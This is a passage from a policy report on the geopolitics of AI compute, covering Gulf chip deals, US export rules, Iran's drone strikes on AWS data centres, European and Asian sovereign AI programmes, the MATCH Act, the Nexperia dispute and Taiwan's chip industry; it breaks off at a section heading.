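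Humain has much less than that running. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that by September 2026 Humain had a working cloud service on Nvidia chips for Saudi ministries and companies, and a second system on AMD chips. Builders began work that month on the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Nebius, a foreign cloud company, has provisionally agreed to take up to half of that capacity from late 2027.

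Humain's latest Nvidia plan covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, under 3 per cent of its 2030 target. Customers may be harder to find than chips. Humain says it will sign up tenants before it builds and borrow against their contracts. This is sensible, but it makes the targets depend on demand that nobody has yet shown. Humain has found some lenders at home, and in November it signed $667 million of financing deals with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

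### From licences to a list of approved buyers

Washington first approved chips for the Gulf one company at a time. Microsoft says that licences from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, and that in September 2025 the Trump administration allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. The actual number of chips was much smaller, because the A100 is an older chip and Microsoft was importing GB300s, which are several times as powerful.

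In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell them out. At the ratio of chips to power in Humain's plans, 35,000 GB300s need about 80 megawatts, so the chips approved for G42 would have filled about a twelfth of Stargate UAE.

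A rule of 10 July 2026 removed that limit for the UAE. Government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies operating there, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) notes that the UAE is the only member of its new, favoured group of countries that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences.

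A shipment to the UAE avoids the licence only if the buyer and every end user are on the approved list. Suppose G42 orders 10,000 chips and intends to pass 1,000 of them to a state-owned oil company. The order needs a licence because the oil company is not on the list and the government's exemption does not cover state-owned firms.

G42 and Core42 must also "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. The law firm expects the rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states.

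Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that he had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. A conflict of interest would make the administration's assurances about security harder to trust, though it would not prove the policy wrong. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule also ends the debate that individual licences had provoked within the administration over chips for companies like G42.

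### Whether the deals keep China out

Supporters of the deals want Gulf governments to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers can offer an alternative. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy". Once a ministry writes its software for Nvidia chips and stores its records in an American cloud, switching suppliers will be expensive, and more so every year. The ministry will also need replacement chips, which Washington could withhold.

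The argument that Huawei will take the Gulf market if the United States doesn't sell there is weak for now, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. If the United States had refused to sell chips to the Gulf in 2025, the region would probably have had fewer chips rather than Chinese ones. The argument will be stronger if Chinese factories catch up in the 2030s. A better reason for the deals today is the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China. The UAE has the money and electricity to host Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips, and American officials would find this hard to stop without Emirati help.

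Critics fear that the chips will still help China, either because someone re-exports them or because a Chinese company rents them in the Gulf. The UAE is a trading hub, and BIS acknowledges in its own rule that smugglers might exploit the country's transport links. But chips are hard to divert from a huge campus, because inspectors can count racks in one building much more easily than they can trace servers through a chain of resellers, as the Megaspeed affair showed.

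Renting out chips is harder to police, because an inspector can confirm that every chip is in place without knowing who is using it. The May 2025 agreement therefore reserves the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and commits both governments to stricter checks on customers. The July rule leaves other American restrictions on end users in force, even for approved companies. The November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies applies to data centres anywhere, including the Gulf. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in late 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" in building the systems it needs to comply with American law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. Microsoft part-owns G42, so an independent audit would be more persuasive.

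Licences cannot remove the risks created by a data centre's location. If American companies train or store their best models in Abu Dhabi, a foreign government controls the electricity, the police and the airport, and could use that control to bargain with Washington or let in spies. The demand that G42 become American may be meant to help, because it would presumably give American courts and regulators more power over the company, but the data centres would still be in the UAE. Washington would still have considerable leverage, since chips age within a few years and the UAE relies on American weapons, but that leverage would not protect the data centres from a missile attack.

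### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, drones had directly hit two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and another drone had damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

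Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, and Bahrain's interior ministry also blamed Iran for the attack there, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

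The damage impaired services for banks, businesses and government bodies. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails, for example because of a fire or a power cut. But in Bahrain, Iran disrupted one zone in March and a second in April, after which the whole region was unavailable. In September AWS said that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE, or recover data held only in those places, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It was still repairing the other two UAE zones.

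Most customers avoided losing data because AWS had told them after the first strikes to move their work to other regions. They restored it there from backups or copied what they could still reach. If Iran had hit both Bahraini zones on the same night, many more customers would presumably have lost data.

### Building under threat

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. Two people told Reuters the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned in October that data centres and AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

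Emirati officials are redesigning the campus in response, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Stargate UAE is expected to go ahead at its present site with extra protection, but the other four gigawatts will probably be spread across several sites around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and dedicated drone and missile interceptors. They may put the most sensitive data, such as military records, inside mountains. G42 says the work is progressing as planned and that it reviews the details continuously, which does not contradict Reuters' account.

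Frelinger and Mueller recommend this kind of hardening for American data centres, and the UAE's plans show some of its drawbacks. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Dispersal also slows training more than it slows the running of finished models, because training works best when the chips are close together. Dispersed data centres in the UAE might therefore suit banks and ministries well enough but be less attractive to a laboratory that wants to train its next model there.

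### Iran's example and the great powers

The strikes show that a state can disable a modern commercial data centre with drones and keep it out of service for more than six months. They also weaken the assumption that an enemy will spare a privately owned site. Amazon's customers included banks, but the Guards treated the company as a target because it also had military customers. By that standard, China could treat nearly every large American cloud company as a target in a war over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same to Alibaba or Tencent.

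Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence that a great power would attack data centres in peacetime to stop a rival's AI. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to weigh whether a strike would start a war. It wanted to punish the United States and its partners, and nothing suggests that it feared any AI being trained in Bahrain. It also hit buildings in small neighbouring states, whereas China would have to expect American retaliation, which might eventually become nuclear, if it bombed a data centre in Virginia.

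The strikes did little to reduce America's total computing power either. AWS lost buildings, but most of its customers carried on elsewhere. An attacker would have to destroy far more to halt a national AI programme, but might need to hit only one site to interrupt a single training run.

If a large share of American AI moved to the Gulf, a rival such as China could attack it without bombing American soil, and might hope that Washington would respond with less force. Such an attack would badly hurt China, because it buys much of its oil from the Gulf states. China could instead leave the threat to Iran, which has already shown that it is willing to carry it out. With 200 megawatts nearly ready in Abu Dhabi, the Gulf does not yet have enough computing power to make an attack tempting. At five gigawatts it might, particularly if an American company were training its most advanced model there.

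## Middle powers in Europe and Asia

The Gulf states could offer Washington capital and fast access to electricity in return for chips. Most middle powers in Europe and Asia have less to bargain with, and they worry that the United States or China could cut off the computing power they depend on. Some governments have responded by building their own AI capacity, and others by joining a great power's supply chain. A few control something the great powers cannot easily replace and can use it as leverage. Many combine these strategies. India, for instance, funds its own models and has joined an American-led group.

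### Building at home

Governments that build their own AI capacity usually call their aim "sovereign AI", meaning that they own compute, models and data or have assured access to them, so that no foreign government can cut them off. The European Union began with public supercomputers and now funds 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers computing time and technical help. The EU's fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 world ranking, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys the machines. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. The ranking overstates Europe's position because most companies with giant AI data centres do not enter it.

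On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories". It hopes to raise €30 billion, a third of it from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each site would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips, but Agence Europe gives a lower minimum for medium-sized sites, of 25,000 in the first phase and 75,000 in the second.

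| | Medium-sized sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Public money for the EU's AI gigafactories will buy computing time, so the owners must pay for construction first. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's purchases can reach 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that national governments must at least match them. Suppose a large site costs €5 billion, including €4 billion for computing equipment. The EU could then buy €680 million of computing time, and an equal national contribution would bring public money to €1.36 billion, or 27 per cent of the total cost. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion of its planned €5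 billion. The rest depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

No gigafactory exists yet. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the latest delay "very regrettable" and said she hoped projects would start within a year, according to ECO's *Comisssária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for the large sites now have until 30 December. Bids for the medium-sized sites close in February 2027. The winners can take 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so some sites may not open until 2029.

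Bidders are also becoming sceptical, mainly because they worry that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies make up the shortfall as "anchor customers", and Open Future points out that the services they sell may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. The chips will be American too, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Owning the hardware still offers some protection, because the US government can block new chip sales more easily than it can take back chips already in Finland or Spain. But without new chips the sites would fall behind within a few years.

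France relies more on private money. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of investment pledges, including up to €50 billion from the UAE. France has Mistral, probably the EU's strongest AI developer. ASML bought about 11 per cent of Mistral for €1.3 billion in September 2025, and in March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris. The French telecoms groups Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium preparing a gigafactory bid, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026). France has models that businesses already use, but much less computing power than Macron's total suggests.

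India's national AI mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. It subsidises the rent on privately owned chips, so that start-ups and universities can use one for less than a dollar an hour. By the end of 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips. The mission also supports models for Indian languages, and one beneficiary, Sarvam, unveiled a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The budget is too small to fund a frontier laboratory, but it could support useful services in languages such as Tamil and Marathi.

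South Korea has a more ambitious plan for a national model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to receive chips and data, and asked them to reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. It dropped two teams in January 2026. One was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, and was dropped because its model used a component from Alibaba. The other three, led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, had already released working models. South Korea still needs American chips to run them. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them to the government and the rest to four large companies. Nvidia has a strong reason to stay on good terms with South Korea, because it needs the country's memory chips.

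None of these programmes is large enough to alarm Washington or Beijing. The EU's €30 billion, spread over seven sites and several years, is only slightly more than the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt. The programmes may keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier withdraws, but they are unlikely to reach AGI first.

### Joining the American supply chain

Japan is spending heavily on factories that rely on its partners' technology. In November 2024 the government planned at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by 2030. It subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto that began production in late 2024. For more advanced chips it is backing Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer. It had promised the company about ¥1.7 trillion by the end of 2025. Rapidus uses technology from IBM and chip-printing machines from ASML. It produced its first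 test transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, but it still has to show that it can make chips reliably and find enough buyers.

Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI. It lets officials investigate abuses and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The law places a light burden on American developers selling in Japan, which suits the Japanese government because it wants to attract them.

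Japan still faces Chinese pressure despite siding with the United States. In June 2026 China placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). In September Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit its exports of a chemical used to make chips (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). The two governments were already quarrelling over Taiwan, so chip policy explains only part of the pressure.

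The United Kingdom has less to offer in manufacturing. In January 2025 it promised to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and that July it opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. In September 2025 American companies pledged to invest £31 billion in Britain alongside a technology agreement between the two countries. Three months later the United States suspended the agreement over unrelated trade disputes.

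Britain's more unusual asset is its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Its researchers test frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking. This gives British officials knowledge of American systems that few other governments have. But developers grant this access voluntarily and could withdraw it if Britain used the results to restrict them.

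The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with eleven signatory states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). India signed in February 2026, and by the summer the group included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean defends the group but lists complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* adds that the group's declaration does not appear to be binding in the way a treaty is.

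On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners, none of them EU members, were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security.

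Members hope for investment and steadier supplies, but signing the declaration did not protect them from new American controls. The day after Singapore signed, BIS announced its November rule, which restricts chip shipments to Singapore.

### How Malaysia and Singapore answered the November rule

Malaysia decided to comply with American restrictions on AI chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wanted an American chip had to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also promised to comply, and expected the two governments to find common ground in talks.

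Malaysia does not yet have the information it needs for compliance. When a newspaper asked about data centres' Chinese customers, the trade ministry had no details from the operators, many of which have confidentiality agreements with their clients. The government now plans a law that would make data centres declare the chips covered by American controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government has also told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies that BIS blacklisted. Johari has been more cautious about accusations of smuggling, saying in November that he had seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported chips.

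Malaysia has a lot to lose because data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which includes six months of disruption to data centres. That loss is modest for the whole economy but would fall heavily on companies with Chinese customers. Analysts expect American operators to gain ground because they are exempt from the import licence, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Malaysia once welcomed investors from both the United States and China, but it may end up hosting mostly American data centres.

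Singapore relies more on its own law. Singaporean and American authorities are both investigating Megaspeed. In February 2025, well before the November rule, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The government said then that it would not let companies use their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' controls by deception. This approach lets Singapore help Washington without formally enforcing American law, although the practical result may be much the same.

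### Dutch leverage and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has more bargaining power than Malaysia because of ASML's monopoly. The Dutch government has so far used that power mainly to support American policy. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, and since 2023 the government has also required licences for some older models. Further controls in 2025 closely followed American ones but required ASML to apply to the Dutch government for its licences (Tom's Hardware, *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, 2025).

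The MATCH Act would take away much of that independence, because American controls would apply to Dutch companies if The Hague did not match them within 150 days. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took the unusual step of lobbying Congress in person. He accepted the need to keep sensitive technology from enemies but said cooperation had to be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In November the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

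The dispute is partly about money. China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief warned that a complete ban on servicing Chinese machines could cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The current bill's softer licensing rule could have much the same effect. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for about three years of expansion, but IO+ reports that without maintenance their factories would start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

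According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. American supporters of the bill have reason to complain about this, but the Dutch can fairly reply that Washington approved hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips for China while asking Dutch companies to give up sales. A bill that restricts only the allies' side of the trade will be hard for any Dutch minister to defend at home.

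Japan's public position on the bill is less clear. The bill would affect Tokyo Electron's servicing and some of Nikon's chip-printing machines. In 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under its own law, without naming China as the target. It could do the same again to avoid appearing to follow orders from Congress. China's recent measures against Japanese companies give Tokyo a reason to negotiate quietly.

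### The seizure of Nexperia

China showed in 2025 that it can also exploit Dutch dependence. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that control things like car lights and windows, many of which sell for a few cents each. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the US blacklist, so the US ownership rule of 29 September covered Nexperia too.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 law. For a year, the company could not move its assets or replace senior managers without his approval. He said serious management failures threatened Europe's chip supply. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang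 would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the blacklist. Karremans denied acting on American orders.

On 4 October Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. This hurt European manufacturers because Nexperia sent about 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a part carmakers can use. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop production, but most European assembly lines kept running on existing stocks. The disruption was worse among parts makers. Bosch sent workers home or cut their hours at plants in Germany and Portugal, and ZF reduced shifts at a German factory. Honda's plant in Mexico was the first large car plant to close.

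China began to exempt civilian exports after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures remained in force. The European side of Nexperia had already stopped sending silicon to the Chinese side, and the two sides kept fighting over payments and control.

The case shows that a state that holds one chokepoint can still be vulnerable at another. The Netherlands supplies machines that China cannot replace, yet it had to back down over parts worth a few cents. It could have threatened to stop ASML's remaining sales to China, but that would have cost far more than Nexperia was worth. Beijing could carry out its threat more easily because it had little to lose from stopping exports of cheap components. The Dutch also depended on Washington, even in a dispute over a Dutch company, because a meeting between Trump and Xi made a settlement possible.

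### Whether middle powers make the rivalry safer

Middle powers can make war less attractive by keeping both great powers dependent on the same suppliers. ASML's machines make chips for American and Chinese customers, and a war would interrupt the supply to both. Case-by-case Dutch licensing also gives Chinese leaders some reason to expect trade to continue, which in Copeland's theory makes war less likely. The MATCH Act would weaken that expectation by showing that American rules can reach suppliers who want to keep trading. But sales to China also help it catch up, so anyone who thinks a large American lead deters war will consider them dangerous.

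Middle powers have also brought the United States and China together. Britain persuaded both to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Singapore hosted researchers from both countries in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. Neither meeting restricted any weapon or model. The meetings are evidence that the two governments will sometimes accept a third country's invitation, which is useful but much less than mediating in a crisis.

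On the other hand, middle powers give the rivals more places to compete. Nexperia, the Malaysian data centres and ASML have all become subjects of dispute between Washington and Beijing, as well as problems for their host governments. Pax Silica encourages this competition. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, told the Hudson Institute that the AI race was "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century". Chinese officials who hear that will struggle to see the group as a plan for reliable supplies, even if South Korea or India joined to secure them.

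These disputes are still far from causing a war. The two powers have used licences and investment to compete for middle powers, and no government is likely to fight over a data centre in Johor. The larger danger is that the world's suppliers divide into two groups, because a war would then interrupt less trade and both powers would have less reason to avoid one. By this reasoning, a middle power does more for peace when it keeps selling to both sides on its own terms, but the November rule and the MATCH Act leave it less freedom to do so.

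### A coalition to limit superintelligence

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues propose that middle powers form a coalition to stop the AI race rather than adapt to it. They argue that allying with a great power is a poor strategy. If the ally reached superintelligence first, the middle power could not make it keep its promises, so the commitment problem arises between allies as well as rivals. If the ally lost control of its AI, the middle power would suffer along with everyone else.

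Under one proposal, middle powers would form a coalition whose members ban the development of superintelligence at home and let others check their compliance. Members would also restrict trade with countries outside the coalition, especially in goods needed for AI. The coalition could start without the United States or China, and each new member would make it more expensive to stay out, until both countries found it better to join.

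In principle, a few middle powers could seriously damage AI development. A South Korean embargo on high-speed memory could reduce chip production within months. A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect, since factories would keep the machines they have but lose access to new ones, spare parts and eventually maintenance. Japan could stop supplying essential chemicals. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, and a laboratory with several hundred thousand of them could go on training models for years. If superintelligence is only two or three years away, an embargo might come too late.

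An embargo would also affect the two great powers unequally. China already cannot buy ASML's best machines or the best memory chips, so cutting off both countries would hurt the United States much more. That could help China catch up and might persuade Washington that its allies had changed sides. To treat the rivals equally, the coalition would also have to end ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China, which is much of what the Dutch government is now resisting in the MATCH Act.

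The states with the strongest chokepoints are poorly placed to defy Washington. Japan and South Korea host American troops and depend on American nuclear protection. The Netherlands relies on NATO, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California. The United States could retaliate by withholding those light sources, chips or cloud services. A coalition of states such as Canada, France and Brazil would have more political freedom but could not stop the supply of AI chips by itself. To win South Korean and Dutch cooperation, it would need to compensate both countries for lost sales and replace American protection, which it could not do quickly however much it spent.

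Public opinion might change this if an AI system caused a disaster, because governments would then weigh the risk of angering the United States against a danger their voters could see. Without such a disaster, South Korea seems very unlikely to stop memory shipments to Nvidia for a treaty that neither great power supports.

Middle powers are better equipped to help the great powers keep to a limit that both want but neither trusts the other to observe. Inspectors could compare what each country declares with ASML's records of where it has installed its machines and memory makers' records of how much they have shipped to each chipmaker. Malaysia's planned register of chips could serve the same purpose for data centres there, and Britain's AI Security Institute could train the people who test the models. Washington and Beijing would still have to accept foreign inspectors at their most sensitive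 sites.

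## Taiwan's chip industry and the risk of war

Taiwan has a stronger chokepoint than the Netherlands or South Korea, and its position is far more dangerous. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long declined to say whether it would fight for the island. Both powers use chips from Taiwanese factories, and many people believe this helps keep the peace. AI policy may be changing that, because Washington is trying to keep the best chips from China and to move more of their production to the United States.

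### What would stop if the factories stopped

TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan's semiconductor success more than TSMC* (2026). Other estimates are lower, largely because they differ on which chips count as advanced. Using 2024 figures, Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of capacity at 62 per cent for the most advanced processors and 31 per cent for older kinds.

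Taiwan also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its high-speed memory. TSMC roughly doubled the capacity of its main packaging method, CoWoS, during 2025, to about 80,000 wafers a month, and was aiming for about 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. Nvidia had reportedly reserved more than 60 per cent of it. TSMC has no advanced packaging plant outside Taiwan yet, so even processors made in Arizona usually have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

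If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but Nvidia, AMD and most of their competitors would have very few new AI chips to sell. An attacker could stop the plants without hitting them by cutting off Taiwan's fuel imports. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and usually stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity.

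In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40 per cent, South Korea's by 23, China's by 11 and America's by 6.6, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

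According to 吳 (2026) in *若台海開戰「全球恐蒸發10.6兆美元」 彭博報告揭各國逃不掉*, the model's total includes the effects of blocked shipping, sanctions and falling share prices as well as lost chips. In the war scenario, makers of advanced electronics outside China produce 75 per cent less. In a blockade, they produce 60 per cent less, and makers of cars and household appliances produce 30 per cent less.

An earlier version of the model assumed that manufacturers would cut output in line with their supply of chips, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*. Companies with stockpiles or substitutes would cut less, so the estimate may be too high, though it would be far too low if the war became nuclear.

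### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a book of that name in 2001. The argument has four steps.

1. The United States and China both need chips from Taiwan and could not replace them quickly.
2. A war would stop the factories, whoever won it.
3. Both governments know this, so both expect to lose heavily from a war.
4. China therefore holds back from attacking, while the United States helps Taiwan to deter an attack and avoids provoking one.

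The second step is the most secure. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. An invader that captured the buildings intact would still lack spare parts, chemicals and software support. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself, to ensure they would be unusable. Taiwan's defence minister rejected the idea in 2023, and Beijing might not believe such a threat, since carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's own economy.

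The fourth step is weaker. China also refrained from invading in the decades before TSMC existed, so the American navy and the 130 kilometres of rough water in the Taiwan Strait can explain much of the peace. America's dependence on the factories also gives it a better reason to prevent a war than to join one. Once the factories have stopped, fighting cannot restore that year's supply of chips, and Chinese planners may expect American leaders to recognise this.

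The shield also depends on Chinese leaders expecting great damage. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) summarises a 2026 assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that Chinese planners want a quick victory. Leaders who believed they could win in a few days might expect to lose much less than Bloomberg's model predicts.

The shield also does little against pressure short of war. In January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew for a few minutes over Pratas, a reef that Taiwan controls in the South China Sea. Leonard (2026) reports in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* that European officials saw the flight as part of a plan to wear Taiwan down by small steps. No single step like this is worth fighting a war that would cost trillions of dollars, so fear of war may restrain Taiwan's friends more than it restrains Beijing.

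### A China with less to lose

American export controls may weaken the shield, because the fewer chips China gets from Taiwan, the less it would lose if a war cut off the supply. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and China's developers cannot legally buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list.

Fearon's model illustrates the effect. Suppose China has an even chance of winning a war over Taiwan, and fighting would cost it the equivalent of 40 per cent of what is at stake. War is then worth 10 per cent of the stake to China, so it prefers any peace worth more than that. If export controls cut its cost of war to 30 per cent, war is worth 20 per cent, and China might no longer accept a status quo that once satisfied it.

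Destroying Taiwan's chip plants could improve China's position in AI. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but Nvidia's production would collapse without Taiwan, while SMIC could keep making Huawei's chips on the mainland. The United States would still have far more chips in its data centres, so the gap would close slowly as those chips aged.

Defenders of the shield reply that China needs Taiwan's other chips. The controls do not cover most phone and computer processors, and TSMC still earns roughly a tenth of its revenue from Chinese customers. Smaller Taiwanese firms such as UMC and PSMC make older chips for cars and industrial machines, as Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار.. الصراع الأمريكي الصيني في تايوان* notes. This argument will weaken because China already has about 32 per cent of the world's capacity for older chips, slightly more than Taiwan, and is adding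 more. President Trump conceded on 20 November that China will make its own advanced chips if the United States refuses to supply them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Chips are only a small part of what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, more than half of all goods shipped through it, according to CSIS figures in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Sanctions would probably also stop ASML from servicing machines in Chinese factories, which would hurt SMIC's production.

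Bloomberg's estimates suggest that China's expected loss from a war is large but falling. In January 2024 it estimated that a war would reduce China's output by 16.7 per cent in the first year, and in its 2026 report it lowered that figure to 11 per cent. Its estimate for the United States barely changed. Export controls may have little to do with the lower figure for China, since Bloomberg also revised its model. A loss of 11 per cent would still be one of the worst in China's modern history.

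### Moving production to Arizona

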